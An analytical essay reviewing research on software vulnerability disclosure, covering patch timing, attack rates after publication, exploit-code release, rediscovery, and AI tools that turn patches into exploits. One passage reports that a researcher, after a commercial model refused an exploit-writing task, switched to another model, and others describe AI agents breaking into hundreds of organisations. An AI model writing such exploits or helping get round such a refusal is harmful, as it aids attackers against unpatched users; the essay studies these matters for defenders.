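Most of the software in Arora's data ran on customers' own machines, and most of the vendors learned of the flaw on the same day as everybody else. Such same-day notice has become unusual. *Longitudinal Vulnerability Lifecycle Analysis* (Albedah, Gashi and Howe, 2026) examined more than 278,000 flaws from 1999 to 2025. Of the flaws that were patched, 87% had a patch by the day of disclosure. The figure leaves out flaws that were never patched, but it suggests that finders and vendors now usually coordinate. Vendors therefore now respond mostly to the threat of publicity, and Arora's team didn't measure the effect of that threat.

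Publication also has less room to speed up vendors that are already fast. In the three years Schoen studied, Chrome needed about 5 days to write a fix and 25 more to ship it to users, so publication could not have brought its patches forward by 35 days. WebKit, the engine inside Apple's browser, took 12 days to write a fix and 61 to ship it. To make Apple faster, publicity would mostly have to get it to release updates more often.

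An online service has no shipping stage, because the operator fixes flaws on its own servers. Bad publicity can still embarrass the operator. But outsiders usually can't tell when it fixed a flaw, or even that it had one, so Arora's study would be hard to repeat for cloud services.

The closest evidence concerns ordinary websites. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) looked at cross-site scripting, a common type of flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Site owners took more than seven months on average to fix these flaws, even though the fix is usually trivial. But a large cloud company probably behaves more like the vendors of 2003 than like the owner of a neglected website, because its business customers read the news and can leave.

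The result is much harder to apply to volunteer projects. Open-source vendors were among the fastest to patch in Arora's data, but many were probably companies and large teams distributing Linux. A volunteer who maintains a small package in their spare time has no share price to protect and no staff to move from another project.

The limited evidence does not suggest that publicity makes volunteers much faster. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* compared Java projects that fixed flaws openly with projects that fixed them silently. Projects had a repaired release ready by the official disclosure for 82.8% of the open fixes and 81.6% of the silent ones. An open fix usually reveals the flaw before that date, so the maintainers who fixed flaws openly worked under more publicity, with no visible benefit. The comparison was not an experiment,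 and it did not measure how many days each fix took.

Users can still wait a long time for a fix after a flaw is published. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which about 41% of the fixes came after publication, with a median delay of two months. For 1,285 flaws in Apache libraries, *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 99 days between publication and the first version without the flaw. It describes patches before publication as rare, whereas the Java study found them in more than 80% of cases. The two studies evidently count fixes differently, so the 99-day figure should be treated with caution.

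Publicity may even slow maintainers down. In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), 46 of 49 maintainers said they had spent more time on publicly listed flaws, those with a CVE number, than on flaws without one. One reason they gave was that the public would examine the result. The extra care may well produce a better patch, but people with only a few free hours a week are likely to finish it later. Earlier research found that flaws with CVE numbers get fixed faster, so the question is still open.

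AI has made maintainers' shortage of time worse. *SoK* found that three vendors had recently fixed flaws in their own code at many times their earlier rate, while most of the flaws that finders reported in bulk remained unfixed. The reports differ in age, quality and severity, so bulk reporting may not be the main reason those flaws remained unfixed. But a maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and has 50 others waiting does not need more motivation, so the draft patches that Anthropic includes with some of its reports will probably help more than the deadline does.

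## Does publication bring more attacks?

Attackers read announcements of flaws too, as the scanning for the CDE flaw suggested. Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who had measured how publicity affects vendors, also tried to measure how it affects attackers.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) start from an attacker's profit. An attacker who tries k machines at random will break into about kn(1 − θ) of them, where n is the share of machines with the flaw and θ is the share of users who have patched. If each break-in is worth ρ, each attempt costs c and a working exploit costs C₀, attacking pays when

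k(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C₀.

Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and makes an exploit cheaper to get. It also leads users to protect themselves, which makes attacks less profitable. In a made-up example, an attacker can try 10,000 machines, a tenth of which have the flaw. Each attempt costs one cent and each break-in is worth $1, so trying them all yields a profit of $900. Nobody will spend $5,000 developing an exploit for that, but if somebody publishes one for free, attacks begin. They stop once 90% of the users with the flaw have patched, because the attempts then cost as much as they earn. Publication could therefore bring more attacks at first and fewer later, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

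### Fourteen decoy machines

Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to spot. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for known signs of attempts to exploit those flaws. The records covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

In the raw averages, secret flaws drew more attacks than public ones. Each honeypot received 0.55 attacks a day per secret flaw, 0.45 per public flaw without a patch and 0.07 per patched flaw. But these were different flaws, and most of the patched ones had been public for years, so attackers may have lost interest in them. The secret flaws were also unusual because all of them later became public. A flaw that attackers use heavily is more likely to become public, so attackers probably exploit the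 average secret flaw less often than these figures suggest.

To get around this, Arora and colleagues took the change in attacks on public, unpatched flaws from one period to the next and subtracted the change for secret flaws. By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks per host per day. In a regression that compared each flaw with itself at different stages, the increase was 0.11.

The higher estimate contains a mistake. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table shows this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the estimate from 0.74 to about 0.25.

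Even the corrected figure depends on a single drop in attacks on secret flaws, from 2.38 a day in the first period to 0.11 in the second. The method counts this drop as an effect of publication because attacks on public flaws did not drop too. The standard error of the 2.38 is 2.22, so one or two flaws probably accounted for nearly all the attacks on secret flaws in the first period. Without this drop, the corrected average is slightly below zero. The method also provides little evidence about the moment of publication, since the group of public, unpatched flaws hardly changed during the study, and those under attack had been public for about two and a half years on average.

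The lower estimate is nearly as uncertain. It is the difference between two coefficients with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws. Publication may well have brought more attacks in 2003, but this study is too small to show how many.

### Do patches help attackers?

Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws published without a patch, and 16 days for flaws published with one. They infer that attackers use the patch to find the flaw and can then write an exploit sooner. Project Zero gave much the same reason in 2026 for no longer withholding details while users install a patch.

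The inference is plausible, but the two averages are weak evidence for it. They don't adjust for differences between the flaws, and vendors may have been quickest to patch the products that attackers most wanted to break into. The honeypot records cover only 58 days in total, so many first attacks could have happened on days without records. The paper also reports that the most recently published of the unpatched flaws under attack had been public for 95 days, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 40 days to the first attack.

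The study's estimates of how attacks change when a vendor patches a public flaw differ even more. The first method gives a fall of 0.48 attacks a day, but correcting the same sign error reduces this to roughly zero. The regression gives a rise of 0.17. A third model, designed for data with many zeros, predicts a fall of about 31 attacks per host per day, although no group of flaws averaged more than 2.4 in any period.

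If patches do speed up attackers, coordinated disclosure also brings attacks, as Rescorla assumed. Those attacks may still do less damage, because a user who has a patch available on day 1 can be safe by day 16, but without one may still be exposed on day 40.

### Earlier attacks at 960 firms

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the vendor or security companies privately. The study covered 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems raise an alarm when network traffic looks like a known attack. Bhattacharya, who summarized the paper for a university seminar, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

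Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, and it raised the hazard rate for the first attack on a firm. But the total number of attacks was about the same with or without full disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

In LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics, Mitra and Ransbotham argue that attackers give up when their attacks stop working. If attackers give up sooner after full disclosure, defenders have probably put protections in place sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham therefore say that the result "does not necessarily support a conclusion that limited disclosure is preferable". They presented an earlier version of the study in 2011. According to an audience member's notes on the blog rud.is, vendors were faster to patch flaws that had been disclosed immediately, but the speaker said that the data did not support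 immediate disclosure for all flaws.

The alerts show that attacks stopped but not why. Better protection is a reasonable explanation, and it fits the evidence that publicity makes vendors act faster, but some attackers may have moved on to newer flaws. Better detection may also explain part of the earlier start. Intrusion detection systems recognize attacks on a flaw most easily once someone has written a rule for it, and published details help people write one, as Levy had argued. If rules came out sooner for fully disclosed flaws, the systems would have recorded attacks sooner even if attackers had started no earlier.

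Full disclosure had a bigger effect when people were reporting more flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suspect that attackers take advantage of busy periods, when defenders have to divide their attention. If the same is true now, immediate publication has become riskier, because the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026.

The finding on the total volume of attacks changed between versions of the study. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011) found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the number of attacks and only slightly increased the number of targets. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks*, a 2012 conference paper, again found that attacks began sooner and spread faster. That result is the most reliable because it appears in every version, but the versions are not independent, since the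 2011 and 2015 papers both used alerts from 960 clients of a security company.

The same researchers and a colleague also studied flaws that companies buy from finders and report privately to the vendor, as the Zero Day Initiative does. In two years of alerts, attacks on these flaws spread less widely than attacks on others, firms were less likely to be attacked, and there were fewer attempts overall. Private handling seems to have reduced the number of attacks here, whereas in the 2015 study it only delayed them.

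One possible reason is that some buyers use the flaws to build filters that protect their own customers, as Bilge and Dumitras (2012) explain in *Before We Knew It*. Attackers then have fewer easy targets by the time the flaws are public. The flaws that buyers choose to pay for may also differ from the rest in ways that matter to attackers.

### Zero-days before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras studied what happens to flaws that attackers find first, using records from 11 million Windows computers running products from Symantec, an antivirus company. Antivirus software generally can't recognize an attack on an unknown flaw, so they looked for past attacks once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified malicious files that exploited it. They searched a history of downloads for the earliest copy of any of those files. If somebody had downloaded one before the flaw became public,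 attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011 and could find no earlier report of zero-day attacks for 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, and for 312 days on average. Some may have started earlier, since the download history went back only to February 2008. The method also missed many zero-days, including attacks through websites and many that used documents such as PDFs. Symantec's analysts had counted 43 over the same four years, according to a later article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013).

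These results support Levy's claim that some attackers know about flaws long before the public does. But before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws reached only 236 computers in total, out of 11 million. Attacks using the other three reached about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million. Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, used one of those three flaws, among others.

After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The upper end is probably exaggerated, because the counting method changed on the day of disclosure. Before that day, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files. Afterwards, they counted detections by Symantec's antivirus software, which could also spot malicious documents. The detection records began only in December 2009, when nine of the 18 flaws were already public, so they don't cover the first weeks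 after those nine were disclosed. Also, if a flaw had been used against only one or two computers before disclosure, even a modest number of later attacks would produce a large multiple.

Disclosure may not have caused all of the real increase either. A fast-growing attack is more likely to be noticed, and the flaw then becomes public because of the attack. Still, many attackers seem to have copied the exploits. The number of different malicious files using these flaws grew at least 183-fold, and Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers repackaging their old files could explain such a large rise.

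Some attackers apparently hurry to use a flaw before it becomes public. The file used to break into the security company RSA in 2011 went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure. Some buyers of exploits pay in instalments and stop if a patch comes out. A flaw is worth most to these buyers and attackers while it is secret, so publication makes it less valuable to a few skilled attackers but gives many others a chance to attack anyone who has not yet patched.

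### How quickly attacks follow

Of the flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers exploited on computers in Symantec's records, 42% were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. Newer studies show that the delay can be much shorter. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded attacks on 63 flaws over two years, using about 300 rented cloud servers at a time and constantly changing their addresses. Attacks on critical flaws sometimes came so soon after the announcement that Pauley and colleagues think users may need software that patches itself. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) reports that automated scanning grew rapidly after the announcement of React2Shell, a flaw in a web framework.

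It is harder to say whether attackers in general have become faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the average time from publication to exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. A second measure, which uses the date of the first public exploit code rather than of an attack, fell from 2.3 years to about three hours.

Much of this fall occurs because the data end on 1 July 2026. A flaw published in 2018 and first used by attackers in 2025 counts as a delay of seven years. A flaw published in May 2026 can't count as more than two months, and if attackers first use it in 2028, it isn't in the average. These averages would have fallen even if attackers weren't getting faster, though they may well be.

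Using data from November 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that, for flaws exploited after disclosure, the median time from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation was 298 days. The actual delay is probably shorter, because 2,401 of the 3,756 exploitation dates in their full data are the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. Pauley and colleagues compared their own records with the catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and in half of the cases they had seen attacks more than 30 days before the flaw was listed.

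### Which estimates conflict

The main estimates of how publication affects the number of attacks look very different.

| Study | What it compares | Change in number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Public, unpatched flaws with secret flaws | 0.74 or 0.11 more per host per day |
| Bilge and Dumitras | The same flaws before and after disclosure | 2 to 100,000 times as many |
| *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* | Immediate with limited disclosure | Slightly fewer |
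| Mitra and Ransbotham | Full with limited disclosure | No change |

Mitra and Ransbotham's results are consistent with those of Bilge and Dumitras. All the flaws Mitra and Ransbotham compared eventually became public, so both of their groups could have gone through the kind of surge that Bilge and Dumitras saw. Together, the two studies suggest that attacks rise sharply when a flaw becomes public, and that telling the vendor first delays the rise without making it smaller. Neither study measured what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret permanently.

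The evidence on attacks against secret flaws conflicts. The honeypot study by Arora and colleagues found more attacks on secret flaws than on public ones in its raw averages, while Bilge and Dumitras found that most of the secret flaws attacked were used against only a handful of computers. If zero-day attacks were as rare in 2003 as they were a few years later, 14 honeypots would almost certainly have missed nearly all of them. The honeypots may have caught an unusually widespread attack, or the signs the study searched for may also have matched attacks on similar flaws that were already public. Bilge and Dumitras had data from far more computers, so their finding that zero-day attacks are mostly small is more convincing.

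All of these studies count attacks on particular flaws. They can't show whether publication increases the total number of attacks on all flaws, because attackers who take up a newly published flaw may drop an older one. In 2026, firms with early access to an AI model more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to firms without access, but attackers did not exploit more of them, as Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

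### Counting attacks is not measuring harm

An attempt to break into a patched machine usually does no damage, and a honeypot holds nothing of value. Arora and colleagues warn that they had no data on losses or on which attacks would have succeeded against real defences. They also say that honeypots probably record too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spies use a secret flaw to break into ten companies and do $1 million of damage to each. The flaw then becomes public, and attackers try to exploit it a million times. Most users have patched, so only 1% of the attempts succeed, and each break-in costs the victim $500. Attacks have risen a hundred thousandfold, as in the most extreme case that Bilge and Dumitras reported, but the damage has fallen from $10 million to $5 million. If a tenth of the attempts had succeeded, the damage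 would have risen to $50 million. The number of attacks is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether publication did more harm than good.

A more useful measure would be how many attacks arrive before users can protect themselves. Pauley and colleagues found that coordinated disclosure worked only 56% of the time when every flaw counted equally. But they estimated that intrusion detection rules could have stopped 95% of the attack traffic, assuming users installed the rules automatically. Most attacks came after a defence already existed. The few early ones may have done much of the damage, especially if they came from skilled attackers who had chosen their victims.

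This makes it difficult to judge the harm from full disclosure in Mitra and Ransbotham's study. The attacks came sooner, when machines were more likely to be unprotected, and reached more firms. But if users also protected themselves sooner, fewer of the attempts may have succeeded. We can't tell from the alerts, because they don't show which attempts led to a break-in.

The firms in the study were also paying a security company to watch their networks, so they could probably react to an announcement faster than most. Mitra and Ransbotham point out that poorer and less sophisticated users may suffer more of the harm from disclosure. A small business with nobody watching its network would face the earlier attacks too, but it might not install the patch any sooner.

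## How much technical detail should be published?

A finder who publishes a flaw must also decide how much detail to include. An announcement covers the product affected, the damage an attacker could do and the ways users can protect themselves. A description also explains where the mistake is and how it works. Exploit code goes furthest, since people can run it without understanding the flaw. Culp wanted finders to stop at the announcement, while Schneier wanted them to publish demonstration code too, but not easy-to-use attack tools.

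Different readers need different amounts of technical detail. An administrator can switch off a service after reading an announcement, but somebody writing a detection rule needs a description of the flaw, and somebody checking whether a patch works needs an exploit. The studies of attack traffic mostly compared flaws by when and how they became public, so they can't show how much detail the attackers needed.

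### Most flaws never get public exploit code

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 flaws against two public collections of exploit code. Over six years, 3,164 of the flaws acquired a public exploit, and about 4.1% did so within a year. For those that did, the median time to publication was two days and the mean was 91 days, so a minority of exploits must have come much later. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get exploit code. Severity made only a slight difference, and the number of vendors affected made no apparent difference.

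Public exploits appear within a year for about one flaw in 25, usually in the first few days, when most users have not yet installed the patch.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a much longer delay in their November 2026 data, with a median of 610 days between disclosure and the first recorded public exploit for 1,337 flaws that attackers had used. They explain that their records would not show the date of an exploit first published elsewhere, so many real delays were probably shorter. Householder's figure of two days is the better guide to what a finder faces on the day of publication.

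### Attacks 47 days earlier, then 98

The best-known evidence on releasing exploit code comes from two reports that Kenna Security, which sells software for managing flaws, commissioned from the Cyentia Institute, a data-analysis firm. The first, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6* (2020), covers 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019. For each of the 473, at least one of six sources had evidence of attacks. Cyentia compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose patch came first. Relative to the patch's release, attacks on the first group spread 47 days earlier on average.

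Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* repeated the comparison in 2021 with nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and records from almost 500 organisations. The gap had grown to 98 days, with a median of 90. Cyentia advises readers not to make much of the growth. The gap between the two groups widens over time, so a longer observation period gives a larger average. Neither figure is a fixed number of days that attackers gain when a finder publishes early.

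The comparison also uses far fewer than 60,000 flaws. Only 3.7% had recorded attacks, 6.5% had public exploit code, and 1.3% had both. Cyentia needed flaws with both to compare the timing of attacks, which left at most about 780, and some of those had no known patch date. In volume 6, exploit code preceded the patch for 24% of the flaws according to the chart, or "about a third" according to the text beside it. If the share was similar in volume 7, exploit code preceded the patch for perhaps 200 of the flaws compared.

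The 47 days also measure when attacks happened, not how many there were. The curves in volume 6 follow attacks on each flaw from the first organisation that saw one to the last, and Cyentia points out that 20% of those organisations could mean two firms or 20,000. Three quarters of the 473 flaws turned up at fewer than one organisation in 11,000.

### Cyentia's three hypotheses

Volume 7 tests three ideas about the effects of early exploit code. The first is that it helps defenders by getting users to fix their machines sooner.

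| Fixes in the first year after publication | Exploit code first | Patch first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fix | 63 days | 53 days |
| Time until users had fixed half | 112 days | 97 days |

Users were slower when the code came first, so Cyentia rejected the idea. The averages in the first row, which Cyentia calls an approximation, must leave out many slow fixes, because half the vulnerabilities were still open on day 97 or later. The second row is more informative, but its count starts when the flaw becomes public, and users cannot install a patch that does not exist yet. A late patch would therefore produce a gap like this even if exploit code had no effect. In volume 6, however, Cyentia also counted from the patch and found, unexpectedly, that users were still slower when the code came first. Early exploit code evidently does not make organisations patch much faster.

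Cyentia also writes that the argument that early exploit code "promotes quicker patch release holds little water", but the table can't support that conclusion. It shows when organisations installed fixes, and the argument is about when vendors release them. Suppose exploit code prompts a vendor to release a patch on day 40 instead of day 80. Its customers will still finish installing it later than those of a vendor that had a patch ready on day 0, so in the table the case will look like evidence against early publication. To test the argument, Cyentia would have had to study the vendors, as Arora's team did.

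The second hypothesis is that attacks only seem to start earlier, because published code helps security companies write the signatures their products use to recognise attacks. Levy had made a similar argument about published details. But Cyentia Institute found that signatures tended to come out sooner when the patch came first, which it suspects reflects better coordination among the people handling those flaws. Faster detection is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier attacks, although the two results aren't directly comparable because Cyentia timed the signatures from publication and the attacks from the patch.

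One of the supporting figures is weaker than it looks. For 17% of the exploited flaws, somebody recorded an attack on the day the signature went out, which suggests that attacks were already under way. Cyentia plays this down because less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on that first day. But the chart covers two years, and if attacks were spread evenly, each day would have about 0.14% of them, so a low share on one day is to be expected. That share also does not count attacks before that day, which the sensors could not have recognised.

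Cyentia tested the third hypothesis, that exploit code helps attackers, by comparing exploited flaws that had public code with those that had none. Flaws with code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations. Among flaws that let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine, the difference was nearly thirtyfold. Cyentia concluded that releasing exploits before patches, "or dare we say publicly releasing them at all", helps attackers more than defenders.

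### What else could explain the gap

Exploit writers and attackers may prefer the same flaws. In an invented example where exploit code has no effect on attacks, 100 easy flaws draw 1,000 attacks each and 900 hard ones draw 10 each. Researchers publish code for 50 of the easy flaws and 50 of the hard ones. The flaws with published code then average 505 attacks and the others 65, a nearly eightfold difference that the code did not cause.

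Something like this surely accounts for part of the fifteenfold difference, given how much the type of flaw matters in Householder's data. Ease of attack is a better candidate than product popularity, which probably isn't the reason because volume 6 found only a very weak link between how widely people use a product and how often attackers target it. When Cyentia compared only flaws of one broad type, the difference grew, but flaws of that type still vary widely in how hard they are to exploit.

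In volume 6, 21% of the first recorded attacks came before the exploit code, and people may have published code for some of those flaws because attackers were already exploiting them. Cyentia Institute also acknowledges that some of the recorded "attacks" were defenders testing their own networks, and testers use published code too. In volume 7, about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public exploit, so attackers evidently often work without one.

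A separate problem with the 98 days is that Cyentia counted them from the patch. In the next example, also invented, attackers treat two flaws the same way.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw becomes public | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Patch | Day 0 | Day 50 |
| Exploit code | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| First attack | Day 100 | Day 100 |
| Days from patch to attack | 100 | 50 |

Flaw B goes into the early-code group, and its attacks seem to come 50 days sooner only because its vendor was slow to release a patch. Delays this long were unusual, since 94% of the patches in volume 6 were out within a month of publication. But 60% were out before publication, and for those flaws the time from patch to attack includes a period when few people had heard of the flaw. Cyentia's figures don't separate these effects from the effect of the code.

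Volume 6 ended with a sensible warning that other factors might be at work. For example, the result might hold only for certain types of flaw. Volume 7 nevertheless lists among its key findings that Cyentia "ruled out all other hypotheses that might explain this shift", although it had tested only two.

Kenna funded the research, supplied much of the data and publicized the result. Kenna Security's press release for volume 6, *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), said that publishing exploits before a patch "does not create a sense of urgency" among companies. Kenna helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it gains from showing that exploit code is a sign of danger, though it is less obvious what it would gain from researchers withholding the code. Cyentia did the analysis independently, and all the problems above could have arisen in honest work without a sponsor.

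Anyone repeating this study would also have to know whether the exploit code or the patch came first, but public records gave a patch date for only 15.7% of the flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 90% of those dates. For most software libraries, the first recorded fix is the package that a company such as Red Hat distributes, which can come months after the original project's own fix. An exploit published between the two fixes would then be counted as coming before the patch, even though a patch existed.

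One collector had logged publications of exploit code as attacks. That mistake would distort a study of this kind even more, because the code would appear to bring an attack on the day of its release. Correcting it cut the median delay from an attack to a later patch in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data from 39.5 days to 10.6. Nobody has shown that Kenna's data contained either mistake, but several of its sources are private, so outsiders can't trace the dates back as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy did with theirs.

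Publishing exploit code before a patch exists probably leads to earlier attacks, because it makes them easier when users have the fewest defences. Nothing in Cyentia's data contradicts this. How much earlier is unknown, and 98 days is not a usable estimate.

### When the patch gives the flaw away

Both volumes advise researchers to leave more time between the patch and the exploit. Cyentia Institute praised Project Zero for adding 30 days for that purpose in 2021, which the team dropped in November 2026. The advice depends on attackers having no other source for the details, but they can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. The technique is old. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce patched flaws in Linux, cites a 2009 conference talk on how to hinder people who use it. It used to take a skilled person a good deal of work, but AI models have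 changed that.

Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes a flaw in nginx, a widely used web server. Calif reported it on 10 March, and the vendor released a fix on 24 March. The same day, an AI-based tool that monitors public code changes detected the fix and produced a proof of concept that crashed the program, before any advisory had named the affected part. Calif published its own write-up on 10 April, 17 days after the fix. The delay kept very little from anyone with a similar tool, although crashing a server is much easier than taking it over.

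Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor, helps to maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a security fix publicly for other programmers to comment on before the repaired version was out. Within minutes, his own web server received requests that matched the flaw. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying this took "about ten minutes", far less than the week or two he considers reasonable for releasing a fix.

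Madhavapeddy also tried it himself, and with only a rough idea of what the flaw was about, his AI agents found it. *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they had a working exploit against a test server in under a minute. One commercial model refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to another. Cornelißen adds that the proposed fix was opened on 14 August. The repaired version came out on 22 August, so for eight days anyone could read the fix, but users could not yet install it as a release.

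This evidence comes from one server, and the flaw was a common kind. Automated scanners try common flaws on every website they can reach, so some of those requests might have arrived that morning anyway. Madhavapeddy thinks someone was using software to monitor public code for fixes, which is plausible but hard to prove from a log. His own experiment is stronger evidence, and it suggests that for an easy flaw in a small program, an attacker may need only Culp's bare announcement.

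Criminals are building such tools. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that Google found one designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, writes that the tool was on an attacker's server left open to the internet, and that it also launched the attacks without human help. Faisal says the time users have to patch is shrinking to hours. The discovery shows what the tool's owner wanted to do, but not how often the tool succeeded or how long it took.

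An attack on PaperCut, a print-management program that many schools use, provides better evidence of speed. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the investment firm a16z, summarises the findings of GreyNoise, which monitors internet attacks. At the end of August, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the total eventually reached 395 in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model whose parameters anyone can download.

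| Software | Starting point | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| cohttp | Fix posted for comment | Matching requests on one server | About 10 minutes |
| nginx | Fix released | Proof of concept that crashes the program | Same day |
| PaperCut | Agents start work, four days after disclosure | First break-in | Under 4 hours |
| PHP | Fix | First attempts on Amazon's decoy servers | 12 hours *before* the fix |

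The last row, also from Ezra and Zhang, concerns the PHP flaws that OpenAI and others kept under embargo until 21 October. Attempts to exploit them began four days before the public disclosure and also before the fix, so the first attackers cannot have been working from the fix. Ezra and Zhang say the flaws had leaked. Putting less detail in the announcement could not have stopped attackers who already had it.

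These times measure different things, and they come from cases that somebody found alarming enough to write up. Cases where attackers' tools failed to make a patch exploitable are less likely to be included. Silvanovich calls zero time from patch to exploitation "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of what attackers do. It is a prudent assumption for planning rather than a measured average.

Attackers who have an exploit may also not be able to use it widely. Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, complains that the press now treats every obscure flaw found with AI as an emergency. Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, counts only flaws such as Log4Shell and React2Shell as emergencies, because attackers could use them almost anywhere with hardly any preconditions. He thinks the PHP and nginx flaws of autumn 2026 are largely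 impractical for mass attacks, and he worries that tired defenders will react slowly to the next flaw that is practical for them.

### How much time withheld code buys

Whether a few hours or a few weeks of secrecy matters depends on how quickly users patch. In volume 6, organisations took about a month after a patch came out to fix half of their vulnerable machines, and about five months to fix 80%. These figures cover flaws that attackers were using in 2019 and 2020, at firms that paid for software to manage vulnerabilities, so other firms may well have been slower.

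How quickly organisations fix flaws depends heavily on the vendor. Volume 7 found that they needed about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google's and Microsoft's products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. Cyentia attributes the faster fixes to Google's and Microsoft's frequent automatic updates and well-established disclosure programmes.

The benefit of withholding exploit code after a patch depends on how quickly users install the patch and how quickly attackers can write their own exploit. For a rough estimate, suppose users patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, half of the machines are safe by the time they have it. If they need 10 days, about a fifth are safe. If they need one day, only about 2% are, and for the other 98% the finder might as well have published the code with the patch. If users instead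 take 900 days to patch half of their machines, even a month of secrecy protects only about 2%.

Withholding exploit code therefore helped a good deal when exploits took weeks to write and the software updated automatically. It still helps when a flaw is hard for AI models to exploit. It also helps before a patch is public, because attackers can't yet compare the patched and unpatched versions to find the flaw. An online service may never publish its fix, which leaves outsiders with only the finder's description.

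The case for releasing exploit code has weakened for a similar reason. If a model can write an exploit from a patch in an hour, a customer who wants to test the patch or a company that needs a detection rule can use the model to write one instead of waiting for the finder to release it. Customers without the staff to do this lose most both when finders withhold the code and when attackers get it.

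Announcing a flaw is different, because users who have not heard about it have no reason to hurry to install the fix, even if attackers have already worked it out. Lately announcements have been falling behind fixes. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. In comments quoted by Willison, he says that getting a CVE number used to take two or three days and now takes three or four weeks. He releases fixes without waiting for the number and writes "CVE-PENDING" in the notes. An attacker's software can read the changed code the same day, while a company that tracks flaws by CVE number may not learn for weeks that it needs the update.

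## Would attackers find the flaw anyway?

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until somebody else finds it. Rescorla argued for secrecy on the grounds that rediscovery is rare, while finders who set deadlines assume that rediscovery becomes more likely the longer a vendor takes to fix the flaw.

### Counting double reports

The second person to find a flaw rarely leaves a record of finding it. People gain little by reporting a flaw that is already public, and an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret. Researchers have therefore mostly counted cases in which two people reported the same flaw to the vendor before the patch came out.

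Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws that more than one person had found. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, Ozment confirmed from published reports or by email that at least two people had found the flaw independently. Three people reported one of these flaws within about two months in 2004. Microsoft took more than two years to patch another, and a second person reported it ten weeks before the patch came out.

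Ozment thought his figure was probably too low, because Microsoft may not have credited everybody and because the count stops when the patch appears. He noted that patches usually took less than three months, but patches for eight of the 14 rediscovered flaws took at least that long. This fits the idea that the risk of rediscovery grows with the delay.

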